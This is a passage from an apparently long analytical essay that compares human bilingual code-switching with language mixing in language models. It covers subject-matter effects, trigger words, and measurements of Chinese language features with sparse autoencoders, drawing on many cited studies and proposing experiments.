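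These probabilities are invented, and it is unknown whether anything like this happened in the trace. If it did, the result would resemble Gross and Kaushanskaya's finding that children used their weaker language less when it had several names for a picture. The process would be different, since the children were not picking the largest of three numbers. An easy test is to add up the probabilities for each language at every switch point. If Chinese often has the larger total, many of these switches come from the rule for picking tokens and are weak evidence of which language the model favoured.

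If English has the larger total, "preference" is the right word, because in this context the model gives the English word a higher probability than all its Chinese equivalents together. The preference would still need explaining. An obvious possible cause is the training data, in which "undefined" must appear beside division by zero very often.

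## Technical terms and subject matter

A person can be fluent in two languages and still know how to discuss tax in only one of them. *The Complementarity Principle* (2024), a chapter by the psycholinguist François Grosjean, explains that this happens because bilinguals usually learn and use their languages for different purposes, in different areas of life and with different people. So when a subject comes up, they turn to the language in which they learned it. The engineer Tiezhen Wang, for example, does arithmetic in Chinese but uses English for the subject of unconscious bias.

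The subject can affect which language bilinguals use, even when the listener stays the same. Tiv, Gullifer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Network Science to Map What Montréal Bilinguals Talk about Across Languages*, cite research from 1971 on young Spanish-English bilinguals in a mainly Puerto Rican part of New York. The young people spoke Spanish with their parents and English with their siblings, but sometimes used English with their parents to discuss work or school. In their own survey of 115 bilinguals, Tiv and colleagues found that people discussed more topics in their dominant language and used the other for a more specialised set.

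Shiron, Liu and de Bruin (2021), in *Being a Student or at Home*, looked for a similar division in reaction times. They tested 29 Mandarin speakers studying in Britain or North America, who pressed a button to show whether a string of letters or characters was a real word. Half the real words concerned student life, such as "plagiarism", and half concerned home and childhood, such as "kitten". The two sets were equally common in general use, and native English speakers responded to both about equally fast. The bilinguals averaged 613 milliseconds for English words about student life and 655 for English words about home. In Mandarin they averaged 605 and 613, a difference that was not statistically significant.

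For student life, English caught up with Mandarin but didn't overtake it. This should make switches into English more likely when the students talk about their courses, but it gives no reason to expect English to replace Mandarin. The students reported switching more when they talked about studying (3.1 on a five-point scale) than about family life (2.1). However, they also reported switching more with classmates than with family, and they presumably discuss exams with classmates.

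### Learning in one language and answering in another

Experimenters can separate the effect of the subject matter from the effect of who is present by teaching people something new in a chosen language. *Language and number* (Spelke and Tsivkin, 2001) describes such an experiment with eight Russian-speaking students at Cornell University, who had started learning English at 15 on average. The students practised sums written out in words, such as fifty-four plus forty-eight, choosing between two answers for each. They learned one set in Russian and another in English, seeing each sum six times in a session, and were then tested on both sets in both languages.

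The bilingual participants solved sums faster in the language they had practised them in. This was true even for sums practised in English, although all the participants preferred to do everyday arithmetic in Russian.

The students seem to have remembered the sums themselves partly in the language in which they learned them, rather than only becoming quicker at reading number words in that language. Spelke and Tsivkin tested this by using, in half the problems, numbers that the student also met in the other language, in different problems. If reading speed explained the students' advantage in the trained language, these problems should have been easier in the untrained one. They took 2,840 milliseconds, compared with 2,741 for the rest, so the extra reading practice didn't help.

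The effect did not appear in every task. Students who learned to estimate cube roots in one language were equally fast in the other. In another experiment, eight bilinguals studied invented history and geography lessons. They retrieved exact numbers better in the language of the lesson, but did equally well in both languages on facts without numbers, such as where a band of farmers had met.

Spelke had noticed something similar at home. Her American children could tell her in English what France's national holiday commemorates, but when giving the date, they began with "July", hesitated, and finished with "le quatorze juillet". The complementarity principle predicts this kind of switch, though this is only an anecdote.

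Research on memory suggests that the effect extends beyond numbers. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (2024), a review from Northwestern University, credits Marian and Neisser with proposing in 2000 that memories are easier to access in the language in which they formed. Fernandez-Duque (2025), in an encyclopedia entry with the same title, describes a later experiment by Marian and Fausey. English-Spanish bilinguals learned material from biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one of their languages. They answered more questions correctly when tested in that language, but only if they were about equally proficient in both languages.

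This is hard to reconcile with Spelke and Tsivkin's result for facts without numbers. Their test may have been too easy to reveal a drop in performance, since participants only had to choose between two answers, and a sample of eight could easily be too small to detect a modest effect.

The arithmetic result has held up better, though one study found it only for problems in English. In *Language and the Algebraic Mind*, Zhou, Qin and Roberts (2025) trained 39 Chinese-English students on multiplication. On problems in English, those trained in English took 2,971 milliseconds and those trained in Chinese took 3,773. On problems in Chinese, the language of training made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference for an invented algebraic rule, A#B = A×B + A−B, which suggests that people can learn a rule without tying it to a language. But the two groups' averages for algebra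 in Chinese were almost half a second apart, so the study can't rule out an effect there.

These experiments assigned people a language and measured how it affected their performance, not how often they switched. The evidence that people choose the easier language comes from the picture-naming studies, in which they modestly favoured the language whose word came faster. The performance results suggest that people tie a memory to one language mostly when they remember it as exact words, such as a practised sum or a date. In mathematics, then, a Chinese speaker who learned polynomial long division at an American school could probably carry out the steps while speaking Chinese, but might well call it by its English name.

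### English terms in Chinese traces

QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model that Li and colleagues studied most closely, appears to do the same with technical terms. Besides "polynomial long division", their examples include a Chinese sentence about a variant of the "Cauchy" equation and another about a "Pythagorean identity". They suggest that the model has a limited capacity to store specialised translations, which would mean that it uses the English term because it has no Chinese one, or only a poor one.

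Li and colleagues' own traces count against the idea that the model switches because it lacks the Chinese term, at least for some terms. In the trace about polar coordinates, the model writes in Chinese, including the word "positive", that the angle is measured from the positive x-axis to the line joining the point to the origin. A few lines later it gives nearly the same definition in Chinese but writes "positive x-axis" in English, so it plainly had both versions. In another trace, the model was about to write the Chinese name of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality when a program that Li and colleagues had added to steer its switches forced it into English. The model could still lack a Chinese term for polynomial long division. Asking it to translate a list of the terms at which it switches would be an easy way to find out.

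A shortage of Chinese translations also can't explain switches from English to Chinese. One English trace mentions the ratio of "similar triangles" with the word "similar" in Chinese. Li and colleagues classify this as a short phrase, but "similar triangles" is as much a technical term as "polynomial long division".

A better version of this idea is that the model has both terms, but the English one is often more probable because it appeared more often in the training text. That would bring the model closer to the complementarity principle and lead us to expect more mixing in some subjects than in others.

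### Mixing by school subject

Wang and colleagues compared 18 academic subjects using a multilingual version of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Nine subjects were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the rest were from fields such as philosophy, sociology and management. The questions were in 15 languages by their count, from Arabic to Yoruba. They report entropy values for ten of the reasoning models they tested: five smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

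To measure mixing, they split each trace at its line breaks and had a program identify the language of every line. This gives the share of lines in each language, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which they average over the traces. They then calculate the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

The entropy *H* is 0 if every line is in the same language, and it rises as the lines spread more evenly over more languages. Using natural logarithms, it is about 1.03 when 50% of the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French. *H* describes the mix of languages in finished text, not the model's uncertainty about its next token.

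The STEM subjects had consistently higher entropy than the others. Wang and colleagues show the other subjects only in a chart, so they give no exact figure for the gap. For the largest DeepSeek model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, the STEM values range from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.39 in college mathematics. If the lines were in only two languages and the logarithms were natural, these values would mean that about 2% and 13% of the lines were in the second language. Wang and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the gap, because accuracy did not clearly differ between STEM and the other subjects.

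This is weak evidence about technical terms, though, because labelling whole lines misses most of the single-word switches that Li and colleagues describe. Averaging the language shares before calculating entropy can also produce high entropy when no trace contains a switch. For example, if a model answers five Hindi questions entirely in Hindi and another five entirely in English, the average is half and half, so the entropy is high.

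Equations may distort the comparison even more. A line is labelled "unknown" when the program's confidence in its guess is below 0.5, and Wang and colleagues note that such lines usually mix languages or consist mostly of symbols. They don't explain whether "unknown" counts as a language in the entropy formula. If it does, a page of equations with no foreign words still raises the entropy.

The values for high-school subjects make this a serious possibility. Four of the ten models are shown here.

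| High-school subject | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Physics | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Chemistry | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Computer science | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

All ten models have the subjects in this order, apart from Gemini's tie between mathematics and physics. The order roughly matches what one would expect from the number of equations. Computer science comes last even though programmers everywhere work with English keywords and documentation, which is evidence against English vocabulary as the cause. In high-school mathematics, nine of the ten models also have an entropy between 0.27 and 0.34, which is surprisingly close for models of such different sizes and suggests that much of the entropy comes from the material. Recalculating the values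 without the lines that are mostly symbols could settle this.

Even a clean measurement of entropy would not test complementarity well. Tiv and colleagues describe the same kind of measure for people, based on questionnaires about language use in different settings. Someone who speaks only English at work scores 0 for work. A strict division of subjects between languages therefore gives low entropy in every subject, and a model that did all its mathematics in English would score 0 for mathematics. The share of English lines in each subject would be more informative.

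### Names that may belong to Chinese

In the sentence about the Cauchy equation, only the surname is in Latin letters, and the word for "equation" is in Chinese. Chinese has a standard way to write the name in characters, pronounced "Kēxī", but some university textbooks leave foreign mathematicians' names in Latin letters. A Chinese mathematician who writes "Cauchy" this way has arguably not switched to English.

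A useful test for a loanword is whether people who speak only the borrowing language use it. The equivalent test for a model would be whether the term is common in mathematical writing that is otherwise entirely in Chinese. If "Cauchy" is common there, the model is following a convention of written Chinese. "Polynomial long division" would almost certainly fail this test, since its ordinary English words have ordinary Chinese equivalents.

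Of the three examples, "Pythagorean identity" gives the best reason to think that the model picked up the term from English teaching material. Chinese schoolbooks teach the same formula, but they present it as a basic relation between the trigonometric functions of one angle, without naming it after Pythagoras. The English label reflects how English-language textbooks group the material.

Li and colleagues' program counts mathematicians' surnames as English. Rerunning it with a list of those names excluded would show how much of the mixing depends on them.

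### "Final Answer" as part of a layout

QwQ-32B-Preview ends some of its Chinese solutions with the English heading "Final Answer", in the same bold type it uses at the end of its English solution about Trinkets. The model can also produce the heading in Chinese, as it does at the end of one printed trace, although Li and colleagues' steering program was running in that trace and may have blocked the English version.

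Li and colleagues suggest that such formats may come from fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example answers. If the heading comes from there, it has little to do with mathematics as a subject. Similarly, a person ends a proof with "QED" because it is part of the format of a proof, not because they learned geometry in Latin.

Changing the subject of the prompt could help distinguish the two explanations. If the subject affects the switch, the English heading should become rarer when a Chinese prompt asks about Tang dynasty poetry. If the model has learned a layout, the heading should appear there too, provided that the model reasons at similar length and gives a definite answer. The model is copying mixed text if its fine-tuning data contains Chinese solutions with English headings. If the headings appear only in English solutions, the model has carried the phrase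 over into Chinese itself.

### Chinese entrance exams

Li and colleagues also tested the model on 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. They expected such problems to appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. If subject matter determined the model's choice of language, it should have stayed in Chinese. The model still switched to English, even though it was more accurate when the researchers forced it to use only Chinese.

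This contradicts the subject explanation less than it first seems to, given the words at which the model switches. In one printed trace, the model works on a fill-in-the-blank problem about the sides of a triangle. It uses the Chinese terms for the law of sines, the law of cosines and the radius of the circumscribed circle. It switches to English when it notices a mistake in how it has labelled the sides, writing "Wait, no, in standard notation". So the school terminology is in Chinese, as the subject explanation predicts, and the English begins with a self-correction.

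One trace, which Li and colleagues chose to illustrate something else, can't establish a pattern. But it suggests a better comparison than the total number of switches. Researchers could count only how often each technical term appears in English, comparing traces for gaokao problems with traces for MATH500 problems, which were translated into Chinese from English. If English terms are much rarer in the gaokao traces, the subject influences vocabulary, and the remaining switches need another explanation. If they are equally common, the model's preference for English covers mathematics generally, and the source of a problem makes little difference.

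### What "learned in English" means for a model

For the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, "learned in English" has a clear meaning. They learned mathematics in Chinese until they entered university, where the teaching was in English, so many of them must know some advanced terms only from English lectures. A language model has no comparable school years, because developers generally mix text in many languages during training. The training data for a model like QwQ-32B-Preview probably included any common mathematical term many times in both English and Chinese. "Learned in English" can then mean only that the English version appeared more often, either overall or in similar contexts.

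Frequency matters for people too, but Spelke and Tsivkin's results suggest that it isn't the only factor. Practising the same numbers in other problems in the untrained language didn't help their students in that language. The link was between a language and a particular fact. To say that a model's knowledge was "learned in English" in this stronger sense, researchers would have to show that the model also links facts to the language of the text it learned them from.

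Researchers could adapt the experiment by inventing some theorems, giving each an English and a Chinese name, and training a model on explanations of the theorems, with a random half explained in English and the other half in Chinese. Other training text would mention both names equally often without explaining the theorems. The model would then solve problems in Chinese that require the theorems. If it used English names more often for the theorems it had learned from English explanations, the language of learning would matter in addition to the frequency of the names, which would be a parallel with people. If it showed no such preference, frequency would be the better explanation.

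For existing models, the evidence has to come from the training text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace language mixing to it. Alibaba has not published the training text for QwQ-32B-Preview. The Olmo models have open training data, but their traces stayed in English when Winata and colleagues tested them, so there may be few switches to explain.

If a model switches often and has open training data, it would be useful to count how often each term appears in English text, how often its equivalent appears in Chinese text, and how often the English term appears inside Chinese sentences. A model that switches mainly at terms much more common in English text than their equivalents are in Chinese text would resemble a bilingual who knows a subject mainly through one language. If the count of English terms inside Chinese sentences predicts the switches better, the model is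 more likely copying how Chinese writers already mix the two languages.

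## Preceding words and rising activation of the other language

A speaker's switch to another language may depend on the words they have just said as well as the one they need next. Suppose a German migrant in Australia is speaking German and mentions Bourke Street. The name belongs to both languages, and the next few words come out in English. Michael Clyne, a linguist who began studying German-speaking migrants in Australia in the 1960s, called this triggering. Researchers at Alibaba have since measured what looks like a similar effect in language models running without a reasoning trace, where activity associated with Chinese increases just before the model unexpectedly writes a Chinese word.

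### Clyne's hypothesis and its revision

A trigger word, in Clyne's sense, is one that a speaker has in both languages. Proper names are the clearest case. Borrowed words and cognates also count. Cognates are words with a similar form and meaning in the two languages, like Dutch "appel" and English "apple". Using a trigger word is thought to activate both languages, which leaves the other language more available than usual for the next few words.

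Clyne originally expected the words directly before and after the trigger to switch. Broersma and de Bot (2006), in *Triggered codeswitching*, objected that this assumes people choose a language after they have put their words in order. In most accounts of speech production, speakers choose the language earlier, when they select the words, and they don't always select words in the order they say them. Being next to a trigger in the finished sentence should therefore not in itself affect whether a word switches.

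In the revised hypothesis, selecting a shared word makes speakers more likely to switch languages when they select the next words, wherever those words appear in the clause. This explains how a trigger can be spoken after the switch it causes. Someone might select "hotel" first because it is the point of the sentence, then switch on a word spoken before it.

Broersma and de Bot tested both versions on conversations between three speakers of Dutch and Moroccan Arabic. Switches were more common, to a statistically significant degree, in stretches of speech that contained a shared word. But the transcripts contained only a few dozen switches and a few dozen possible triggers, too few to establish how large the effect is or whether it applies to other speakers.

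Conversations also leave the cause uncertain. Someone describing a holiday in London will use English names, but may use more English because of the topic rather than the names. Broersma (2011), in *Triggered code-switching*, avoided this problem by having Dutch-English bilinguals name pictures in the language indicated by a colour. When the colour required a switch, they named the picture faster if the previous word was a cognate. The topic cannot explain that result, but because the switches were compulsory, it shows only that a cognate makes switching easier, not that it makes people switch more often.

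### Names and switches in five corpora

*Shared Lexical Items as Triggers of Code Switching* (Wintner, Shehadi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the corpus test on a far larger scale. It used Spanish-English conversations recorded in Miami, Spanish-English tweets, English-German Reddit posts, and two collections, from Reddit and Twitter, that mix English with Arabic written in Latin letters. The number of switches ranged from 3,923 in the Miami conversations to 471,334 in the Arabic-English tweets.

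Their trigger words were mainly names, along with cultural terms that have no common translation, such as "taco" and "Ramadan". They left out ordinary cognates like "apple". For every word in a corpus, they checked whether a switch occurred nearby, and then compared shared words with all the others. One of these comparisons, from the Spanish-English tweets, concerns switches from English into Spanish after shared words of English origin:

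| | Shared word of English origin | Any other word |
|---|---|---|
| Switch into Spanish within the next two words | 216 | 17,515 |
| No such switch | 659 | 143,299 |
| Proportion followed by a switch | 24.7% | 10.9% |

A switch was therefore 2.27 times as likely after one of these shared words. The effect is substantial but accounts for very few switches. At the ordinary rate, about 95 of the 875 shared words would have been followed by a switch, instead of 216. The excess is about 120, in a corpus with nearly 9,000 switches from English into Spanish. Shared words of all origins make up only 2.4% of the words in these tweets, so most switches must have some other cause.

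Wintner and colleagues ran 720 tests of this kind, varying the corpus, the origin of the shared word, the direction of the switch and the distance. All but ten gave a statistically significant association. The tests overlap heavily, so these are not 710 separate confirmations. For example, every switch within two words of a name is also within three words of it. Even a small difference will be significant in corpora this large, so the size of the effect is more informative than the number of significant results.

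The association between shared words and switching usually weakened as Wintner and colleagues widened the search from one word to six. In 98 of 120 series of tests, it fell or stayed level at every step. The six-word result does not establish their conclusion that a shared word is associated with switching even from six words away, because the window also includes the nearest words, and a strong effect there could keep the average above normal. Counting only the switches exactly six words away would show whether the association extends that far.

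In almost 95% of the comparisons, the association was stronger when the shared word had to come before the switch than when it could be on either side. This would be expected if shared words help cause switches, but the method for locating switches could also produce part of the pattern. In "Fui a Times Square with my sister", which begins with the Spanish for "I went to", the speaker may already have switched to English at "Times Square". Wintner and colleagues treat the name as belonging to neither language, so they would record the switch at "with" and count the name as a trigger before it.

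If misdated switches explained most of the association, English names should mainly precede switches into English, and Spanish names switches into Spanish. Wintner and colleagues had predicted the same pattern for a different reason, that a name might be more firmly rooted in its original language, but they didn't find it. In the Miami conversations, words of Spanish origin before a switch were more strongly associated with switches from Spanish to English than with the reverse. So the origin of a trigger word apparently doesn't determine the direction of the switch, which fits the idea that a shared word activates both languages.

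The comparison group is a more serious problem. Names are nouns, while "any other word" includes articles and prepositions. Speakers may find it easier to switch after a noun, whether or not both languages share it. Comparing names with ordinary nouns in the same conversations would give a better estimate of the effect.

The English-German posts were the main exception, with eight of the ten non-significant results and 13 of the 22 series that did not decline steadily. Wintner and colleagues suggest this is because English has an unusual status in Germany, where many people understand it but it isn't the language of a particular community. Labelling errors may be a simpler explanation. A program labelled most of these posts, and its accuracy on shared words was only 60 to 66%, mainly because it missed many of them. The missed words would have ended up in the comparison group and weakened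 the contrast.

### An earlier switch as a trigger

If using a shared word makes the other language more available, using a word that belongs only to that language should do so even more. Psycholinguists call this kind of effect priming. In *Primed codeswitching in spontaneous bilingual dialogue*, Fricke and Kootstra (2016) found that speakers in Spanish-English conversations were more likely to switch when the previous utterance contained a switch.

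Priming makes a corpus of switches harder to interpret. If one switch leads to another, switches will cluster, and a name near the start of a cluster will seem associated with every switch in it. The statistical test that Wintner and colleagues used treats each word as an independent observation, so it will overstate how certain the association is.

Something similar may happen in reasoning traces, such as the one in which QwQ-32B-Preview kept returning to the English phrase "positive y-axis". Li and colleagues report the average distance between switches, which isn't enough to tell whether the switches cluster, but their program could measure how soon a second stretch of English follows the first. The measurement would have to exclude English words that the trace had already used, because a model that repeats a term may only be copying it, whereas priming in the stronger sense means that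 one English word makes *other* English words more likely.

### Measuring a "Chinese feature"

Activation in people is a theoretical quantity that psychologists infer from measures such as naming times. Researchers can read every internal value in a model, but working out what the values represent is difficult. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild hidden states by adding together patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. It is "sparse" because it uses only a few features for any one token. For example, the autoencoders released with *Qwen-Scope* for Qwen3-8B rebuild hidden states of 4,096 numbers, using 50 or 100 features at a time from a dictionary of about 65,000.

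Some of these features are strongly active only for text in one language. To find those for Chinese, researchers run text in many languages through the model. They take each feature's average activation on Chinese text and subtract its average on the other languages. The features with the largest differences are the language features for Chinese.

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used these features to study unexpected Chinese in five models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families. They gave the models almost 35,000 prompts in Arabic, Thai, English, French, Vietnamese and Portuguese, none of which called for Chinese. The Qwen3 models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results concern ordinary replies rather than reasoning traces. Deng and colleagues aligned the replies that contained Chinese characters at the first Chinese token and averaged the value of the Chinese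 feature at each position before it. In all five models, the average rose as the switch approached.

The gradual rise in the feature's average activation before a switch resembles the account of triggering in people, in which the other language becomes more active and then a switch follows. But the average can rise gradually even if the feature jumps suddenly in every reply. If it jumps five tokens before the switch in one reply, three tokens before it in another and one token before it in a third, and stays high each time, the average will climb in steps. Plotting individual replies would show whether the feature rises gradually or jumps.

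The averages also cover only replies that switched, so they don't show how often the feature rises without a switch. Those rises could outnumber the ones before a switch, because unexpected Chinese is rare. When Deng and colleagues later fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way, between 0.5% and 1.2% of replies to Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese prompts contained Chinese. Suppose that 1% of replies switch, that the feature always rises beforehand, and that it also rises in 5% of the replies that don't switch. Out of 10,000 replies, it would rise in 100 that switch and 495 that don't, so about one rise in six would be followed by Chinese.

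### Subtracting the feature

Deng and colleagues also intervened in the process. At the last token before the switch, they took the hidden state *x* from the final layer and subtracted a multiple of the Chinese feature *d*:

*x*′ = *x* − λ*d*

λ (lambda) sets how much of the feature is subtracted, and the model then continues from the altered state. Subtracting more of the Chinese feature made fewer replies switch to Chinese. Subtracting the English feature made little difference, so the reduction wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

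The experiment shows that this direction in the hidden state affects whether the model writes Chinese. It says much less about what happens earlier, because the final layer is so close to the output. After it, almost nothing remains except scoring the candidate tokens. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score (its logit) is *x*·*e*, the product of the hidden state and the token's output vector. After the subtraction, it becomes

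*x*′·*e* = *x*·*e* − λ(*d*·*e*)

Suppose a Chinese token scores 16 and a Thai token 15, which makes the Chinese one about 2.7 times as likely. If *d*·*e* is 0.5 for the Chinese token and 0 for the Thai one, setting λ to 4 lowers the Chinese score to 14 and leaves the Thai score at 15, so the Thai token becomes about 2.7 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but a Chinese feature at the final layer should align with the output vectors of Chinese tokens in roughly this way. Subtracting it would then have much the same effect as lowering the score of every Chinese token directly. Subtracting the English feature would have little effect on Chinese scores, as Deng and colleagues found.

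The same reasoning applies to the rise before the switch. The model scores a Chinese word from the hidden state at the token just before it, so if that word is about to score highest, the state must already favour Chinese. A high value for Chinese at that position, measured near the output, may therefore only reflect the coming choice. Higher values several tokens earlier are more interesting, because the model still wrote a token in the right language at those steps.

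Another result suggests that the feature does more than reflect the probabilities of the output tokens. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a penalty for letting the feature rise too high in text that should not contain the language, and compared this with a penalty on the probabilities of the unwanted tokens. If the feature only reflected those probabilities, the two penalties should have worked about equally well. The penalty on the feature gave a lower rate of unexpected switches in all 30 comparisons, across five models, three languages and two training set sizes. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, it reduced unexpected Chinese from 0.81% of replies to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for the penalty on probabilities.

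This is modest evidence, since many of the differences were only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a stronger penalty on probabilities might have narrowed the gap. Still, the feature penalty may have worked better because it acted on the last two layers. Deng and colleagues think they had to subtract so much at the final layer because of language features in earlier layers.

*Qwen-Scope* reports the same rise and the same effect of subtraction, but it shouldn't count as an independent replication. It describes the same procedure on five models, cites Deng and colleagues for the training method, and gives identical figures for the two Qwen3 models. It adds a case study in which a Qwen3 model replied to an English prompt with some Chinese mixed in. A Chinese feature was highly active in that reply, and suppressing it during generation kept the reply entirely in English. Since the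 researchers identified the feature from a reply that already contained Chinese, this case doesn't show that the feature rose before the switch to Chinese.

A stronger test would be to *add* the Chinese feature several tokens before a point where the model normally continues in Thai. *Qwen-Scope* reports a similar test on endless repetition, in which suppressing the associated features reduced repetition and amplifying them made normal replies repetitive. If briefly adding the Chinese feature led to Chinese a few tokens later, the feature would be much harder to dismiss as a reading of the next token. It would also help explain why a switch occurs at one place and not another, which the fixed length of a token's output vector cannot explain.

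### Replacing one token

Once a model has written a word in the wrong language, that word becomes part of the text it continues from. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) tests how much this first word affects the rest of the reply. The experiment used Llama3-8B, a chat model that often replies in English to prompts in other languages. In each faulty reply, the researchers replaced only the token at the confusion point, where the reply switches to the wrong language, with the one produced by a version of the model given multilingual training. They then let Llama3-8B continue from there.

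The prompts were in 15 languages. Excluding English, where almost nothing needed correcting, an average of 32.0% of the original replies had every line in the right language. Replacing one token raised this to 66.8%, fixing about half of the faulty replies. The share rose from 34% to 86% in Italian, but only from 33% to 50% in Turkish. The model with multilingual training reached 96.7%, so one corrected token was often not enough.

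This resembles priming in that one word affects the language of everything that follows. However, most of the faulty replies were probably in the wrong language almost from the start, rather than switching in the middle. In Arabic, 33.0% of replies were entirely in the right language, and so were 33.7% of all lines. If the faulty replies had typically begun in Arabic and changed to English later, they would have contributed many more correct lines. The replacement therefore usually gave the reply an Arabic opening. The replacement token also came from a better multilingual model, so it may have supplied a good way to begin the answer as well as the right language.

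*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* reports a related result for s1-32B, a reasoning model that normally reasons in English. The researchers began its trace with the equivalent of "Okay, let me try to figure this out" in another language, and added a translated "Wait" after any reasoning the model had finished. Averaged over ten languages other than English, 95.8% of the reasoning was then in the intended language. When they let the model finish reasoning in English and only then added the translated "Wait", the average was 11.4%, ranging from 48.4% for German to zero for Thai and Swahili.

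The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the second figure also includes the English before the added word. A trace could continue in Japanese after "Wait" and still be mostly English. Measuring only the text after the added word would fairly estimate how often one foreign word changes the language of a trace. Even so, the result for the opening agrees with that of Nie and colleagues. The language a model starts in strongly influences the language it continues in.

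Nie and colleagues also estimated which tokens Llama3-8B would favour at the step before each confusion point if its output came from an intermediate layer. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the ten leading candidates even when the model went on to answer correctly. In the last few layers, tokens in the right language overtook the English ones in correct replies but not at confusion points.

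In Llama3-8B, English is already dominant and the model fails to move away from it within a single step. Because the model starts from English every time, it needs no trigger to end up there. In the replies that Deng and colleagues studied, by contrast, Chinese intrudes on text in another language, and the Chinese feature rises over several steps. Clyne's hypothesis fits the Chinese case better, because it explains why a language that was in the background becomes available.

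### Words copied from the question

If the prompt is in another language, a trace can also switch at words taken from the prompt. In the quote-and-think pattern, an s1 model quotes a Japanese question inside an English trace, and the question may look like the trigger.

The training data provide a better explanation. Yong and colleagues found that 68.3% of the English traces in the s1 models' training data quoted phrases and reasoned about them. In at least half of these traces, the phrases came directly from the question. The models seem to have learned to quote the question, which produces Japanese text when the question is in Japanese.

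A trigger word in Clyne's sense comes before a switch and makes the following words more likely to be in the other language. In quote-and-think, the quoted phrase is itself the switch, and the trace returns to English when the quotation ends. If Japanese words generally made more Japanese likely, a trace full of Japanese quotations should tend to drift into Japanese. This seems rare, since nearly all the sentences were entirely in English. The quotation marks may help prevent the drift by marking where the foreign words stop.

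Some of the text the model quotes, however, was not in the prompt. In the problem about fibre for a robe, the model made up a different Japanese wording and wrote in English that this would have changed the meaning. When the researchers forced the model to reason in Japanese, it wrote an English version of the question, "how many rolls are needed in total?", before continuing in Japanese.

Researchers could look for real triggering in traces from Russian-language problems by checking whether whole Russian sentences tend to follow soon after a Russian quotation. Of the four languages that Yong and colleagues examined, Russian had the most whole sentences in the language of the question, with the trace switching from English to Russian and back. If these sentences appear just as often elsewhere, the quotations are probably not triggering them.

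### Does a shared word raise the feature?

The human and model accounts both describe a language becoming gradually more active until a word from it appears. To show that the similarity goes further, researchers would need to link the preceding words to that rise in activation. In people, they have evidence that shared words are associated with switches, but they only infer the activation. In models, they can measure a language feature directly, but Deng and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and *Qwen-Scope* report no test of whether cognates or names raise it.

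The switches that Deng and colleagues studied are also poorly suited to such a test. Thai and Arabic share few words with Chinese and use different scripts, so a name rarely looks the same in Chinese as it does in either of them. The researchers chose Chinese, Russian and Korean partly because a program can recognise their scripts. Clyne's hypothesis applies most naturally to pairs like German and English, which share an alphabet and many words. This overlap makes switches much harder to detect automatically.

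An experiment could use pairs of German sentences that differ in one word, such as "Hotel", which English shares, and "Gasthof" ("inn"), which it doesn't. The English feature should be more active on the German words that follow "Hotel" than on those that follow "Gasthof". Measuring it on "Hotel" itself wouldn't be enough, since the feature might respond to that word because it is common in English text. Researchers could then check whether an English word becomes more likely, and whether removing the extra activity cancels the effect. Positive results at all three steps would show triggering by a shared word in a model.

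Even then, the mechanism might differ from the human one. In psychological accounts, activation lasts for a while and then fades. A model calculates a new hidden state at each token, using stored information about all the earlier tokens in its context. A name can therefore affect a later word through that stored information, without keeping a language "switched on" in between, and may do so even thousands of tokens later. Measuring how the effect changes with distance would help to distinguish the two mechanisms, so the German experiment should place the shared word at different distances from the point of measurement.

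Researchers could also look for triggering in existing reasoning traces with the method of Wintner and colleagues. In Chinese mathematical text, the nearest equivalents to shared words are items such as "sin" and "ABC", which Li and colleagues' program already treats as neutral. Researchers could compare how often QwQ-32B-Preview switches to English just after a formula with Latin letters and just after one with only digits. Both kinds of switch follow mathematical notation, so a higher rate after formulas with letters would be a reason to suspect that the letters trigger switching.

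## Uncertainty and predictability at the switch point

A speaker's previous words make some next words easier to predict than others. After "the laundry room is in the", most listeners would expect "basement" and few would expect "attic". Psycholinguists have found that bilinguals tend to switch languages at words that are hard to predict. Researchers at Cohere found that a chat model tended to slip into English at points where several next words were likely. An unpredictable word is different from an uncertain point, because a word like "attic" can be hard to predict even where most listeners expect the same other word. This difference affects what a comparison between people and models can show.

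### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal is a property of a particular word. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If "basement" has a probability of 0.9 and "attic" has the remaining 0.1, the surprisal of "basement" is 0.15 bits and that of "attic" is 3.32 bits.

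Entropy is a property of the point just before the word. It is the average surprisal of all the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

In the example, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, whichever word comes next. If the speaker says "attic", that word has high surprisal even though the entropy before it was low.

If people switch at surprising words, they should switch more often when they are about to say "attic" than when they are about to say "basement". If they switch at uncertain points, the choice between those two words should make no difference.

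### Guessing the last word

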